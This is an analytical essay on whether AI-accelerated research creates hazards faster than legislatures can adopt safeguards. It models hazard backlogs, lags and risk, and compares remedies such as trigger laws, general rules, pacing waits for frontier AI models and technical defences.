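arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then only two to nearly double again. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every hundred papers. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and to work out what it should expect of authors who use AI.

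The cap did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent, and one month is too short to judge the policy. The cap affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers, so the total can still grow if more people submit.

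Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, accepts that volunteers face a hard problem but objects that the amount of science entering the record is now "set by human bandwidth" instead of by how much science people do. An archive can at least turn papers away. A government can restrict research it funds or licenses, but a group building a weapon in secret will not ask for permission.

Unfinished software repairs can pile up too. If a public ledger listed 5,000 flaws found with AI, and the software's maintainers had fixed 200 of them, only 4 per cent would have a recorded fix.

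This could mean the maintainers are overloaded, but a new queue can look the same even when they are not. Suppose finders report 400 flaws every month and maintainers fix each one exactly a year later. After twelve months the ledger would list 4,800 open flaws and no fixes, but from then on maintainers would fix 400 a month and keep pace. Distinguishing the two cases would require counts from several dates. Repairs are also mostly technical work, so even a real backlog would not show how fast people can reach collective decisions.

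### Less unprotected time, but more hazards at once

The backlog can grow without increasing danger in the long run. Suppose the same fifty hazards will eventually arrive at any pace of research. The total time people spend unprotected is then fifty times the average lag. If safeguards speed up at all, this total falls, however much faster the hazards arrive.

To turn unprotected time into risk, suppose each open hazard has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper about risks from AI itself, explains the standard way to combine such risks. If the yearly risks add up to R, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−R). With 300 hazard-years, R is 0.3 and the probability is 26 per cent.

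| | Old pace | Laboratory hazards, research 10 times faster | Software hazards, research 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for all fifty to arrive | 100 | 28 | 12 |
| Hazards open at once | 3 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| Total hazard-years | 300 | 138 | 138 |
| Risk per year | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Risk from the whole list | 26% | 13% | 13% |

This table leaves out the committee's limited capacity. With software hazards, each year would be four times as dangerous as before for about twelve years, but the risk from the whole list would be half as great. If safeguards did not speed up, the total would stay at 300 hazard-years and the risk at 26 per cent, but people would face that risk over a much shorter period.

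Whether this counts as an improvement depends partly on how far ahead someone looks. Over any twenty years at the old pace, people accumulate 60 hazard-years. At the new pace they accumulate 99 from laboratory hazards, because more of the listed hazards arrive in that time. An elected government has good reason to worry about that increase even if its successors will have less to deal with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is compatible with both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that accelerated progress would pose distinctive challenges because decision-making would struggle to keep up, but they say they are not arguing that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

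### The case that faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach a similar result with a more general model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They consider existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest version, the risk per year depends only on how advanced technology is. If the world must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, spending five years there instead of ten halves the risk from that stage. Faster progress may raise the risk per year for a while by bringing dangerous stages forward, but it also shortens them.

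In this model, if advanced technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, and faster progress can make it come sooner but not make it more likely. If technology does become safe enough, faster progress lowers the total risk. Stopping progress altogether would be the worst choice, since the world would stay at a risky stage until something went wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

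They then add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the government spends more on safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after similar curves for pollution. In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

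*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses an earlier version of the model and summarises the trade-off as bigger yearly risks but fewer years of risk. It also finds the data consistent with the idea that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

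Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result requires everything that affects risk, including defences and policy, to speed up together. Slow deliberation breaks this condition. If safeguards did speed up as much as hazards in the fixed-list example, the backlog would stay at three and the total would fall even further, to 84 hazard-years for laboratory hazards. The government in their model also sets the best policy immediately, without years of hearings and negotiation. They acknowledge both limits and write that policy failures could reduce the benefit of acceleration or reverse it.

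### What could reverse the result

In their own example, safety measures improve over time regardless of technology, and the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor inversely proportional to the square of time. If technology grows with the square root of time, the yearly risk after 99 years is a thousandth of its starting level, and the total risk over all future years is finite. If technology grows with time to the power 1.5, the yearly risk after 99 years is still a tenth of its starting level. It keeps falling, but so slowly that the total is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

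The fixed-list calculation avoids this because each lag starts when its hazard arrives. But some safeguards arrive on a fixed date, regardless of when the hazard does. If a new inspection agency will open in 2046, a hazard that would have arrived in 2040 has a lag of six years. If that hazard arrives in 2032 instead, the lag grows to fourteen years.

Faster research can also shorten a head start. Suppose people see a laboratory hazard coming nine years ahead and immediately start work on a safeguard that takes ten years. They are unprotected for one year. If research is ten times faster, the safeguard takes 4.6 years, but the warning shrinks to about 2.5 years, so they are unprotected for about 2.1 years, twice as long as before. Acceleration therefore does the most harm to the best-prepared governments, since those that start only after a hazard arrives have no head start to lose.

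Saturated capacity can also reverse the result, but only if it lasts long enough. The committee that settles three safeguards a year falls behind when 4.2 software hazards arrive each year. If there are fifty hazards in total, they stop arriving after twelve years and the average lag is about five years, still less than the original six. If there are 200, the queue grows for 47 years and the average lag rises to about twelve years, so total unprotected time is about twice what it would have been without AI.

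Hazards may also be more dangerous together than apart. A cyberattack on hospitals, for example, would do more damage during an engineered epidemic. If all the danger came from pairs of open hazards, the risk at any moment would grow roughly with the square of the backlog. Faster research also gets through the list of hazards sooner, which shortens the period of risk, so the total risk is multiplied by the hazard speedup divided by the square of the safeguard speedup. At a tenfold research speedup, the total risk falls by about a quarter for laboratory hazards but rises by about 80 per cent for software hazards.

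Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for something similar when they consider risk from developing a technology instead of from living with it. Gan compares the two kinds of risk to those of a mountain expedition, where both the days spent at altitude and the stretches climbed are dangerous. Climbing faster reduces the number of days but not the number of stretches. Acceleration leaves the total risk from development unchanged if each new technology carries a fixed risk whatever the pace, but raises it if introducing several at once is more dangerous than introducing them in sequence.

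A good policy response makes this less likely, because some precautions cover many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way. Other precautions, such as protective equipment, must be provided separately for each laboratory.

Finally, an open hazard may grow more dangerous as more people learn to use it. Suppose one group can use a laboratory hazard when it arrives, and the number of groups doubles every two years. When the safeguard arrives six years later, eight groups can use the hazard, and they have had access to it for a total of about 20 group-years. If AI speeds up the spread as much as it speeds up the arrival of such hazards, the number doubles about every seven months. The safeguard then arrives after 2.76 years, when there are about thirty groups, but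 the total has risen to about 24 group-years even though the lag has more than halved. For software hazards, the number would double in under three months and pass 3,000 before the safeguard arrived, unless the spread slowed because most people who wanted the tool already had it.

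## Which changes would narrow the gap

In the example, 4.9 laboratory hazards are open at once when research is ten times faster, compared with three before AI. This backlog is the arrival rate multiplied by the lag, so people could bring it back to three by shortening the lag from 2.76 years to 1.7 or by cutting the arrival rate by 39 per cent. For software hazards, the lag would have to fall to eight and a half months, or the arrival rate would have to fall by 74 per cent.

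### Starting before the hazard arrives

The lag starts when a hazard arrives, so work that people finish before then does not add to it. Slow steps that AI does not shorten take up 2.4 of the 2.76 years. If a legislature completed 1.5 years of those steps in advance, the lag would fall to 1.26 years and the backlog of laboratory hazards to 2.25.

One way to narrow the gap is to pass a law that takes effect only when a particular event occurs. For example, a law might require companies that sell DNA-printing machines to check their buyers once the machines fall below a certain price. Legislators could argue about the checks while the machines were still too expensive for most attackers.

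annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a trigger for AI models in more detail. A legislature would set a minimum testing period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which a developer could use a new model only for safety tests. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of them was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could release a model early to deal with a specific incident. The legislature would not need to vote on each new model, but somebody would have to judge what counts as substantially more capable. A price is easier to check, though it may be a poorer guide to danger.

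Some preparation is possible only before research speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes reform of slow-moving institutions in this group. It also recommends teaching decision-makers about the likely challenges now, so that they have less to learn later. This would shorten the lag without requiring anyone to guess the exact form of a hazard.

A law with a trigger does require a guess. In *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, January 2026), the legal scholar Dickinson warns that regulators who act early write answers into rules before the questions have settled. Those rules may lock in early designs, and they can be hard to correct because American agencies face so many procedural steps that they increasingly avoid making rules at all.

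If only half of the hazards matched a law prepared in advance, the average lag in the example would be 2.01 years and the backlog would be 3.6. Reducing the backlog to three again would require 72 per cent of hazards to match. Legislators could improve their chances of a match by preparing more laws, but this also takes time. The committee settles three safeguards a year, so it would fall behind if it prepared two laws for every laboratory hazard, which would mean 3.6 laws a year.

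### Covering more with each decision

Lawmakers need less foresight to write a general rule. Dickinson argues that lawmaking need not keep pace with technology, because people can already sue for harm, enforce contracts and prosecute criminals whatever technology is involved. He thinks new laws about technology should be rare, modest and general, and that judges should adapt existing principles case by case. He describes a recurring pattern of wonder, then fear, then legislation, from the printing press to comic books and video games. The resulting laws can favour large companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

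If Dickinson is right, many new technologies have a safeguard when they arrive. Premise 3, that safeguards depend on deliberation, would then be true mainly of past deliberation, in which people agreed on the general law.

His argument works well for fraud, which is illegal whether the swindler uses a letter or an imitation of a relative's voice. It is much weaker for an engineered pathogen, although he includes biotechnology among the fields that existing law can handle. Someone who started an epidemic could never compensate the victims, and a court could hear the case only after people had died. A general rule would have to apply before any harm occurred, for example by requiring a licence for a whole class of laboratory work.

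David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, also prefers a general rule. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline AI companies. Liability avoids a queue because nobody has to approve a product before it is sold, but it has the same weakness when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Export controls can work before the damage is done. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with the controls.

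General rules help most when decisions have to queue. A general law that covered 30 per cent of the 4.2 software hazards arriving each year would just about stop the committee's queue from growing without limit. If it covered half, the committee would make 2.1 decisions a year, and each would take about 14 months on average, including the wait.

Somebody still has to decide whether a broad law covers a new case, so part of the delay may move from the legislature to the courts. Broad laws also affect more people, who may bargain over them for longer. One statute covering four hazards saves deliberation only if it takes less time to agree on than four separate statutes would.

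### Adding capacity

A second committee would also stop the queue of software hazards from growing. If arrivals and decision times vary at random as before, the average time per safeguard would settle at eight months with two committees and four and a half with three. Adding more committees could not bring it below four months, because each decision takes that long on average.

Dickinson quotes an earlier article's conclusion that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. As a result, they turn to experts in the industry they regulate, which gives large companies an opportunity to shape the rules. Hiring independent experts could improve decisions even where it did not speed them up. But hiring cannot give an agency legal authority it lacks, and an agency with twice as many lawyers must still complete every procedural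 step.

### Slowing research

Slowing down research would make hazards arrive less often. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 within two days. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare these tools in advance and were not yet calling for a slowdown.

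They turned to the government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company thinks it can slow down alone. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a shared pacing framework themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in effect that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He hoped pacing could give safety work an extra year or two, and welcomed the additional time for public deliberation.

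*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a significantly more capable model could help improve future ones. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The proposal mainly addresses risks from AI itself, but it matters for other hazards because more capable models also speed up research in biology and software.

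Such a wait deliberately adds a step that AI cannot shorten. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to develop and AI cuts this to 18. If research stopped for 60 days after each generation, the cycle would take 78 days, and the speedup could never exceed threefold, however fast development became. But developers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the wait would slow research less than this.

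*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily as an experiment, would delay it by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the group's modelling, so their broad agreement is weak confirmation.

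These delays are shorter than the lag. Even if legislators used all 126 days to prepare safeguards, that would cover only an eighth of the 2.76 years, while Amodei's extra year or two would cover 36 to 72 per cent. A single delay also leaves the eventual backlog unchanged, because once research has sped up, hazards arrive as often as they would have without the delay.

Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. He thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project has also discussed allowing only models at least nine months old to assist AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's commitment to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres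 an hour in thick fog near a precipice.

Sacks objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, while the many firms making small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a reasonable worry about audits and risk assessments, which may cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which in Amodei's wording applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A firm adapting a small model would not have to wait unless legislators widened the definition. Safety advocates, however, argue that small models are risky too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

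VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws were passed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. That is a short time for a legislature, but it shows the difficulty of relying on a law to slow research. Such a law has to go through the same stages as other laws, and research continues in the meantime.

A lasting slowdown would reduce the backlog, but it would also slow research on safeguards. If governments held the research speedup to twofold instead of tenfold, the lag would rise from 2.76 to 4.2 years. For the fixed list of fifty hazards, the total risk would rise from 13 to 19 per cent, though people would face it over about 60 years instead of 28. Slowing only the research that leads to hazards would avoid this. If that research were twice as fast as before AI and research on safeguards ten times as fast, the lag would stay at 2.76 years and the backlog would fall to 2.3.

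### Safeguards that need no new law

Technical defences can shorten the lag. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, helped by a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The total does not show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work. The company's managers could order all of this themselves, without waiting for a legislature to agree.

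Suppose a technical defence would have taken six years before AI, and AI speeds up all but 10 per cent of that work. With research ten times faster, the defence takes 1.14 years. If such defences were available against half of all hazards, the average lag would be 1.95 years and the backlog of laboratory hazards would be 3.5. Governments could increase the share of hazards with such defences by paying for development in advance, though some hazards may have no adequate technical defence.

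Emergency powers, delegation to agencies and voluntary standards could also shorten the lag.

### The remedies compared

The table applies each remedy to the example in which research is ten times faster. With advance laws, a year and a half of the slow steps is finished early. The general rule is already in force and needs six months of enforcement work for each new hazard it covers.

| Remedy | What it changes | Average lag (years) | Laboratory backlog | Software backlog |
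|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.76 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| Advance laws for half of hazards | Starting date | 2.01 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| General rule for half of hazards | Number of new decisions | 1.63 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Extra capacity | Time spent queueing | 2.76 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 60-day wait for new AI models | Date when research speeds up | 2.76 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| All research only twice as fast | Arrivals and lag | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
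| Only hazard research held to twice as fast | Arrivals | 2.76 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Technical defences for half of hazards | Unaccelerated share | 1.95 | 3.5 | 8.3 |

Extra capacity makes no difference in the table because the table leaves out queues. If the committee were overloaded, as it would be with software hazards, adding capacity could matter more than any other remedy. The ranking of the other remedies depends on the assumption that each covers half of all hazards. A general rule that covered only a tenth of hazards would do less than advance laws that covered half.

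Combining remedies helps, but software remains difficult. If a general rule covered half of software hazards and technical defences covered the other half, the average lag would be about ten months and the backlog would still be 3.5. Only slowing the research that leads to hazards brings both backlogs below three, and that requires officials to tell dangerous research from useful research in advance. They often could not do this for software, because a program that finds flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker.
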